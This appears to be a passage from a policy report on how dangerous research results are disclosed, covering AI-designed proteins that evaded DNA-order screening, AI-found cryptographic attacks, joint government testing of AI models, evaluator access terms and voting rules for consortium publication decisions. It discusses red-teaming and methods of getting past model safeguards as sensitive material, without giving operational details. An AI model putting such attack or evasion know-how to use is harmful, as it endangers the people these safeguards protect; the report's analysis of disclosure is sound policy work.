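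On average, the updated software still missed 3% of the variants that the team thought most likely to work. Checking orders also doesn't stop people from making DNA on their own equipment. James Diggans, a co-author who works for a DNA company, discussed that gap in *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. He wanted several layers of control and noted that a 2023 US executive order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers.

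If the researchers had waited for a perfect fix, they would probably never have published, because design tools keep improving. One scientist who commented for the Science Media Centre thought it mattered most that they had recognised the problem early. The scientist expected the harder task to be predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. That needs many more researchers than the dozen who wrote the paper, which is a reason to tell the field about the problem.

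### How IBBIS checks applicants

*Science* published the finding, an outline of the approach and the results of the repairs. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code under an arrangement Horvitz described in October 2025. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to working software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy before they receive anything.

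The virologists of 2012 had no institution willing to do this job. Microsoft found one, IBBIS, and gave it an endowment meant to support the programme indefinitely. The plan provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

The oversight is less reassuring than the funding. The committee answers to IBBIS, not to a public authority. Microsoft paid for the programme, and Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote the paper. This conflict of interest is not serious here, because everyone involved wanted the checks repaired, but it would be if a company used a gatekeeper it had funded to keep critics away from embarrassing data.

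Horvitz's outline describes how applicants get approval but not what happens to those turned down, and it mentions no right of appeal. There also seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied since October 2025, how many IBBIS has refused, or how long decisions take. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the system works, is too strict, or has hardly been used. IBBIS could publish yearly totals, with broad reasons for refusals, without revealing anything sensitive.

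### HAWK, a system nobody used yet

The first of the 2026 cryptography decisions was the easiest. It concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message is genuine) designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes an international team that included Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

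On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker can manage.

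Anthropic published the attack on HAWK openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems needed repair, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The post also described a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack works only on a deliberately shortened version of AES, so it didn't affect any system in use either.

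Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the two findings differ in how easily others can check them. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert still has to judge whether the theorem proved is the one that matters.

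### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published its next findings, in papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These two US standards are in use and are meant to resist quantum computers. One paper contained a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that both standards use.

Two weeks earlier, on 16 November, Anthropic had sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers, so anyone alarmed by the attack could immediately read an independent judgment of it.

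The judgment was that the attack does not break the standards. For a lattice made of *k* components of size *n*, and with *k* fixed, its running time is

n^(O(log n)),

which grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. Leaving out the constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an exponential attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

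The attack's constants make it useless for now. CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards, and older attacks need much less computation. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain strength by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so the slow growth in operations as *n* increases does not carry over to them directly. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion a day later in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). In early December, the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

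CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon. Publishing it may therefore eventually help an attacker, though only one with a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have. Publication also lets hundreds of cryptographers look for that improvement before an attacker could use it. The panel advised continuing the move to the new standards, choosing their highest security levels, combining them with systems based on other mathematics, and standardising more alternatives.

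It also asked AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. Such results are rarely published, but they are valuable because a strong model's failed attack is evidence that a system is sound and tells attackers little beyond which attacks are unlikely to work.

### The weaknesses announced on 5 December

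Five days after the lattice papers, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement, they said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. The companies consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

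VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been secretly talking to the US government since the summer. They were in contact with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. By this account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

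Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA".

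As in the protein study, the people who could act heard first, but the repair was much larger. Four DNA companies could test and patch their software under a promise of secrecy, whereas everyone who runs encrypted services has to replace vulnerable cryptography, and that is too many people to trust with a secret. The NSA therefore had to ask the public to act without explaining why. On 2 December it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to the post-quantum standards, and eight large technology companies supported it.

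*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. The public had just read about the lattice papers, and even security experts could not tell how serious the second warning was or whether it concerned the same thing. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The statement of 5 December was partly an attempt to calm people down. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that rumours of AI companies withholding such discoveries had circulated for some time, along with many others that turned out to be unfounded.

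Each reassurance also revealed something about the weaknesses. The public now knows that they are in the mathematics, that they affect cryptography in use, and that they do not affect the post-quantum standards. The Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. Someone with a capable model could now search far fewer candidates to find them. The companies presumably accepted this because the switch would not speed up without some public reason.

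### Why the three decisions differed

| | HAWK, July | Lattice papers, November | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the system in use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did a replacement exist? | None needed | Partly: less efficient designs, with few of them standardised | Yes, the post-quantum standards, but many systems had not yet switched |
| Who could judge the danger? | Anyone who ran the code | Specialists, who had two weeks | The two companies and the governments that were told |
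| What came out? | The attack | The attack, the proofs and an outside assessment | The existence of the weaknesses |

Whether a system was in use does not by itself explain the choices, since ML-KEM was in use when Anthropic published the lattice attack. The deciding factor seems to have been whether an attacker could soon use the details. Nobody could soon use the lattice attack, but somebody could perhaps exploit the December weaknesses, and neither company was willing to let the public test whether that was possible.

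Withholding the methods in December gave people time to switch to post-quantum encryption. Without a replacement to switch to, withholding them would only have postponed the harm. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the remaining protection without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Delay can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, since nobody can re-encrypt the attacker's copy.

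The replacement for the cryptography weakened in December is based largely on the structured lattices that Anthropic had attacked in November. The lattice attack is far from practical, so switching is still clearly right. But the attack is a reason to follow CIRG's advice on combining systems and the NCSC's advice in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) to stay able to change systems again.

### Who should decide

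The main objection to the December decision is that outsiders cannot check it. Anyone could test the HAWK attack, and any specialist can read the lattice proofs, but for the December claim the public has only the word of two companies and the governments they or the NSA informed. The British confirmation adds some support because a second government put its reputation behind the claim, but the NCSC's information came from the Americans, and it is unclear how much of the work it had checked for itself.

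The choice of the NSA as first reader raises another difficulty. The agency protects American networks, but it also breaks codes for intelligence purposes, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody repairs. In this case the NSA acted against that interest by urging a switch that will close the weakness, and it did so sooner than the companies had expected. This counts in its favour, but it doesn't show how the agency treats a weakness that has not become public.

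VandeHei calls the cooperation smart and proactive, but describes the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a secret regulatory regime. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that it's not clear why this remains hidden. Even people who trust the officials have reason to worry, because developers can't comply in advance with criteria they have never seen.

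The NSA is considering going further, with sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reports that these could include security clearances and a first look at findings for the agency, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. One motive for the pause, according to VandeHei, is intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the research and finish it.

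Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found that large companies and independent experts both oppose such restrictions, which they think would damage national security. Days earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people learn to trust cryptography by attacking it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, thinks the scare was overblown and worries more about the NSA's push for control.

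The joint statement gives the critics strong evidence. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third group probably will too, and no agency can keep a mathematical fact secret for long. A pause also stops the research that showed defenders that they needed to hurry. But the critics' argument is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent control. If most large services can switch within a year, keeping the methods secret for that year protects many people, even if the methods become public afterwards. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that any option here is safe. That seems right, and it is a reason to attach an end date to whichever option the government picks.

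None of the announcements so far gives a date for publishing the withheld details. Such a date would put pressure on the people doing the repairs, as it does with software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have set themselves a deadline for switching their own systems but have not said when, or on what condition, they will publish the methods.

### What a consortium could copy

The easiest practice for a consortium to copy is giving outside experts time to assess a result, as Anthropic did when it gave CIRG two weeks. A consortium can send a worrying result to independent experts and publish their assessment with its own paper. The notice period that Horizon Europe partners already owe each other is long enough for this. The consortium needs a list of experts who have agreed in advance to keep drafts confidential. In the five-country example, outside experts could have told the partners within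 weeks whether the hacking test showed any capability that existing free models lacked.

Reporting a problem first to the people who can fix it works if the team can identify them. If the five-country model finds particular flaws in widely used software, the university can report each one to the software's maker and wait for a patch. It can't do this for the model's general ability to find flaws, because no single party can fix that. The partners could therefore follow the protein study's approach for the test report, but would still have to decide separately about the weights.

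The IBBIS arrangement would suit a dataset, a set of prompts or a piece of test software that a few dozen researchers need, and someone would still check applicants after the grant ended. But grants normally pay only for costs during a project, so the endowment would have to come from a partner or a separate public fund. A public funder could endow one gatekeeper for all its projects, which would cost less than endowing many small ones and would avoid the awkwardness of authors paying for their own gatekeeper. The funder should also require an appeal procedure and yearly figures, which it could make a condition of the money.

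If the material were on an export control list, sending it to Geneva could require a licence. A gatekeeper inside the EU would remove the need for that licence, but sharing the material with applicants outside the EU could still require one.

The December procedure is the hardest to copy because a consortium has no obvious government to tell first. An American company reports to the US government, but each team in the five-country group would probably call its own national security agency. The first government to hear might classify the details or ask its team to stop talking, leaving the other four partners with a joint result that the fifth could no longer discuss. Requiring clearances, as the NSA may do, would make this worse, because staff from several countries rarely hold clearances that all the governments recognise.

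The partners could reduce the problem by agreeing, before the project starts, to inform all their national agencies on the same day through one named contact at each. They could also agree how long to withhold a method and who may extend that period. A government could still override the agreement within its own territory, but it could not hide this from the others.

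## Tests of dangerous capabilities by groups of governments

A national agency that is warned about a dangerous model will want to run its own tests, and some governments already test for dangerous capabilities together. Three of the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in the weeks before the network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the network (2024) planned to share research and the results of national tests "as appropriate". The statement doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, and the published accounts of the joint tests don't seem to either.

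### Three joint exercises

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives each institute's scores. Singapore initially measured 89.9% on the mathematics test, while the United States measured 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code and the model's answers and traced the gap to length limits and how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, mainly because the Americans had put more work into their prompts.

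The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold up in ten languages. Britain also tested the French model Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on an internal French cybersecurity test with 13,000 prompts, each of which the model answered ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for either cybersecurity test and warns against treating the exercise as a verdict on whether any model is safe to release. The full report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has an annex of sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers.

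The third exercise covered agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led those on hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the network published the results at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
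|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The US, the UK and Singapore ran the tests | Nine members, plus American help with the hacking analysis | Nine members, without the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Models A to F, all unnamed |
| Tests | Public | Public, plus the internal French test | Mostly public, plus new tasks from Kenya |
| Scores | For each institute | For safeguards, but not for hacking | By model, language and type of risk |

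Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, whereas both full reports list nine participants, including the EU. The American help in early 2025 may explain the higher figure. The United States also contributed indirectly to the third exercise, which used an American version of Cybench.

### What the third report leaves out

The report on the third exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives detailed methods and scores. It lists the public tests used, the settings and the known mistakes. Model A passed about 46% of the fraud and privacy tasks on average, and Model B about 23%. In the hacking tests, doubling the computing budget for each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the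 agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

The main omission is the models' names, and the report gives no reason. The institutes may have wanted to avoid ranking companies in an exercise about methods. Withholding the names can't have been meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, because both models in the hacking tests were free to download and did poorly on the harder challenges.

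Leaving out the names of the tested models makes results harder to check. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a public summary, states that Model F became less accurate as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random answers are, while Model E's accuracy hardly changed. The full report has the two models the other way round. It is probably right, since its charts and statistical analysis agree, but outsiders can't confirm this by rerunning the test because they don't know which models to use.

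None of the three exercises forced the members to decide what to do with a dangerous result. The members used mostly public tests and mostly downloadable models, and said they were studying how to test rather than what the models could do. The whole network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. Singapore and South Korea have jointly tested whether agents can do routine work without leaking data, according to a summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

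### Access by goodwill

Decisions are harder when an institute tests a company's unreleased model. Britain's AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model.

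An institute that needs a company's agreement to test its model has a reason to be discreet about what it finds, although outsiders cannot tell whether this has influenced any of AISI's reports. It also can't easily share a result with nine other governments if the company agreed to show the model to only one.

An institute is much freer to publish results about open-weight models. The AI Security Institute studied how far downloadable models trail closed ones at hacking, and named the two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It reported that the lag, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Attackers can learn from this which free models are good at hacking, but they could probably find the same models by trying a few, and every other government learns how long it has to prepare.

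### The EU's own testers

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has hired a consortium to assess cyber risks, including models that find software flaws, write code to exploit them or run large attacks. The consortium's members are the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). Capgemini will model new kinds of attack, develop tests and assess particular models when the AI Office asks.

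It is unclear who owns the consortium's results or who may publish them. The Commission's service contracts normally give the EU ownership of the results and require contractors to get its written approval before publishing. If this contract follows that pattern, the three members are suppliers, unlike the partners in a Horizon Europe project, and the AI Office decides which results are published.

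A single decision-maker would avoid the deadlocks that the five-country consortium could face. But the AI Office is also a regulator, and it may need to keep a test result confidential while it builds a case against a developer. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and security-sensitive information it obtains under the Act. Developers would therefore probably see the findings well before the public, if the public saw them at all.

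LNE also belongs to the institute that represents France in the international network. The laboratory could find a weakness while working for the AI Office and be unable to tell the governments it runs joint tests with.

Two EU bodies are testing models themselves, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, is examining a couple of Chinese open-weight models, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre is studying Chinese models alongside American and European ones. The Joint Research Centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. One official said safety and security are not the main focus of its study.

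No developer can stop either body from publishing what it learns about a downloaded model. But neither body seems to have announced plans to publish, and neither had talked about the work before the October statements. For closed models, ENISA depends on the developer for access. It waited months for Claude Mythos 5, and a company's access terms could well limit what the agency may say afterwards.

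### Terms for outside assessors

Private testers working inside AI companies have clearer publication terms than the government network does. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

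OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a standard for judging these terms. It accepts redactions only if they go through a time-limited process and protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Under this standard, evaluators should keep full editorial control and be able to disclose their methods, their access and the terms they work under. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter two months before OpenAI announced its agreement with his organisation.

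Anthropic's terms for METR look closer to this standard. OpenAI's right to redact "confidential information" could be broader than the letter's list, since a company can treat almost any internal fact as confidential. The contracts may define the term more narrowly, however. Anthropic's announced terms do not mention delays. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to test the next model may find it hard to refuse. To address this, the letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

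These rules work partly because each agreement has only two parties. When METR finds something at Anthropic, both know in advance who may cut the text. If Japan and Kenya disagreed about a joint result, they could not tell from the phrase "as appropriate" whose view should prevail.

### How much to tell, and whom

Evaluators want to publish details because a result means little without them. In the pilot exercise, three competent teams measured the same model on the same reading test and got scores more than nine points apart. If a government announces only that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, other governments don't know whether the testers tried hard enough. Countries without their own institutes depend entirely on what others publish.

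The case for secrecy is strongest when a test contains dangerous knowledge. An exam that checks whether a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon needs an answer key containing that information. A full record of how testers got past a model's safeguards shows others how to do it. Published tests also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the questions.

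The network has only partly settled what to publish. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, members agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but what to share "remains an open question", according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026, but the guide does not cover the tests most likely to produce results too dangerous to publish. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that it leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do a task.

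Canada's AI safety institute has gone further in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the network's series on open questions. The post, hosted by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), starts from maximum transparency and then lists three things to hold back: datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers could train on. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators should describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. The public would get results with enough context to understand them, while trusted governments and the model's developer could receive more.

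The pilot exercise supports this layered approach. Singapore corrected its score after exchanging code and records with two other institutes, without having to publish them. A few capable readers can find a mistake, and sharing details with them adds little to what attackers know, so the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to, at least about checking results.

This approach works less well for deciding who counts as trusted. Canada's post gives the network's members as an example, but some of those governments run hacking operations and could use a new attack method. Governments outside the network would get the public version. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Four members of the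 network did not sign the call: the United States, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which coordinates the network.

Governments may therefore share sensitive material in pairs instead. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, the two governments promise to share more information on the risks of advanced AI and to explore coordinated evaluations. Two governments can agree on terms quickly, but their agreement doesn't help countries without such a partner.

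Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, stresses that the factors behind these decisions keep changing and need continuous monitoring. A method of getting past one model's safeguards is sensitive until the developer blocks it. Such a method is less sensitive for an open-weight model, because anyone can already remove the safeguards. Evaluators could therefore publish methods for open-weight models fairly freely but withhold the answer keys, which stay dangerous whatever model people use.

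In the five-country example, the university could ask its national institute to repeat the hacking test. If the other partners' countries also belong to the network, the institute could send its counterparts the full test record. The company would still have to accept losing a product because of evidence that only officials had seen. To avoid that, each partner could name one person at the start of the project who may read the full test record in confidence.

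## How the decision rules compare

A confidential reader can tell the partners how dangerous a result is, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. In nine cases, from the flu papers to the governments' joint AI tests, very different people had the power to decide.

| Case | Who decided | When | Grounds | Who could veto | What came out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | The journals, on the advice of the NSABB | After submission | Misuse against health benefits | Nobody by law, though a journal could refuse | Both papers, revised | No formal route |
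| Dutch licence | One state secretary | Before the paper left the EU | Weapons, health, freedom of research | The Dutch government | Fouchier's paper | Yes, but the court left the main question open |
| Export control on weights | National authorities | Before export | Control lists, public security | The exporter's government, sometimes a second EU state | Weights, since no EU list names them | National courts |
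| Horizon Europe appraisal | The funder, with national experts | Before the grant starts | Classified information, misuse | The funder | Anything from public to secret | None in the Commission's slides |
| Partners' contracts | The partner that owns the result | 15 to 45 days before publication | Harm to another partner's interests | An objecting partner, for a time | Usually the result, perhaps late or cut | Vote, mediation, arbitration or court |
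| Publicly funded open models | Funders and project leaders | Mostly before training | Openness, European independence | Nobody named in public | BLOOM and Prelude 9B, with EUROPA promised | None known |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | In steps over nine months | Signs of misuse | OpenAI | All four sizes | None |
| Protein design and cryptography | The researchers or their companies, some after consulting the US government | After repairs or outside checks, where possible | Whether attackers could soon use the details | Each company, and IBBIS for each applicant | From the full attack to a bare announcement | None known |
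| Joint government tests | The member institutes | After testing | "As appropriate" | Unclear | Methods and scores, once without model names | None known |

The few appeal routes serve people who want to publish or partners defending their own interests. Erasmus MC could take the Dutch government to court, and a company can dispute a breach vote under DESCA's contract. None of the nine seems to have given outsiders, such as a hospital that might be attacked, a way to appeal a release.

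### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The leak happens because any one member can release the result without the others' agreement, not because anyone is greedy.

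The argument needs only a little probability. Suppose publishing a result has a true value *V* for the world, which may be negative. Each of *N* partners wants to publish only if *V* is above zero, but none of them can observe it. Each has an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error that is zero on average and independent of the other partners' errors. Let F(*d*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *d*. If *V* is negative, a partner wrongly favours publishing when the error is larger than −*V*, the size of the harm. The probability of that is

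p = 1 − F(−V).

The partner judges correctly with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all *N* partners judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the harm equals one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, then p is 0.16, so a partner working alone publishes the harmful result 16% of the time. At least one of five partners publishes it 58% of the time, and at least one of twenty does so 97% of the time. Five well-meaning partners who can each publish are therefore more likely to release this result than a coin toss, which would release it 50% of the time.

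In this model, each partner's errors average out to zero, but the group is still biased because its most optimistic member decides, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse because the winning bidder has often overpaid.

Real cases are harder to judge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether the staff were wrong to publish.

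Scientific publishing can work in the same way, because authors can keep submitting a paper until they find an editor permissive enough to accept it. In 2016 a team at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. Two journals refused the paper and a third published it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The two refusals may not have been judgments about safety, since journals refuse papers for many reasons.

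### Vetoes, votes and a single decider

Giving every partner a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken partner can block a useful result. If publication would do good, again by one standard deviation, each partner has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. At least one partner would then block it 58% of the time in a consortium of five, and 97% of the time in a consortium of twenty.

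Under majority voting, three of the five partners have to be wrong at once. That probability is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%, whether the result is harmful or useful. One partner who decides for everybody is wrong 16% of the time in both directions, however many partners there are.

| Rule for five partners | Harmful result published | Useful result blocked | Harmful result published, errors partly shared | Useful result blocked, errors partly shared |
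|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 58% | 0.01% | 41% | 1.5% |
| One decides for all | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Three must agree to publish | 3% | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 18% | 5% | 21% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% | 1.5% | 41% |

The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two partners' errors, which would arise if half of the variation in each error came from a source all the partners share.

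*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats all such voting rules as one family, in which the harm done by each kind of mistake determines how many votes to require. As a rough estimate from the first two columns, if harmful and useful results are equally common, requiring four votes instead of three is better once a wrongful release does more than about 5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Requiring all five is better only when it does about 149 times as much. Nobody can recall released model weights, so a ratio above 5 is easy to believe for a model that helps with serious attacks. A ratio of 149 would require something close to a catastrophe.

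Bostrom and colleagues show that letting one person decide removes the group's bias towards action, even if that person is chosen for being the tallest. They do not recommend this rule, because nothing would correct that person's own errors and few groups would accept it.

Partners can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without a vote if each requires stronger evidence before publishing alone. Under the assumptions Bostrom and colleagues use, if four people can each publish, each should do so only when their own estimate of the value of publishing is at least one standard deviation above zero. This lowers the probability that one of them releases the harmful result from about 50% to 9%. It works only if they know roughly how many others could publish and the others are equally careful.

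### Where the assumptions fail

Partners can talk to each other, which helps a great deal. If all five pool their estimates and act on the average, they publish the harmful result only about 1.3% of the time. Averaging works better than a majority vote because a vote ignores how strongly each partner feels. But sharing the details may spread dangerous information, and people often disagree even after reading the same file.

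Partners who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. In the five-country example, everyone would probably rely on the university's hacking test. Partly shared errors make free publication less dangerous, because five similar opinions are less likely to include one that is far too optimistic. But they also weaken the safeguards, raising the majority's error from 3% to 11% and the probability that all five approve a harmful result from 0.01% to 1.5%.

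*SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives a formula for this loss. If *n* evaluators' mistakes have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators count as 1.7 and twenty as 1.9. Adding members therefore achieves little, and replacing some of them with people who use different evidence achieves more.

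Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong about 5 times in 100 million, but with a correlation of 0.5 this happened about 1.5% of the time.

The evidence may also mislead everyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that larger majorities are more reliable on average but never approach certainty, because some questions come with misleading evidence. Suppose the university tested the model only with its safeguards on, and missed what an attacker could get out of the model by training it further. Each partner might then be wrong 60% of the time, and a majority of five would be wrong 68% of the time, more often than a single partner deciding alone.

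The model also assumes that every partner cares only about the common good. In Commey's model, a private laboratory instead maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If the company in the five-country group values its next product at one standard deviation, its probability of favouring the harmful release rises from 16% to 50%. The probability of release then rises from 58% to 75% if any partner may publish, but only from 3% to 7% under majority voting.

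Conflicting interests can also justify acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. A comment on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that many of those who stayed silent had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their judgment was not a neutral guide to the public interest. The post argues that people who defied their societies have often done great good, and that a norm of deferring to the group would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this view. But the post makes an exception for areas that need particular caution, such as weapons technology, and dangerous model weights are closer to that exception than to Galileo’s astronomy.

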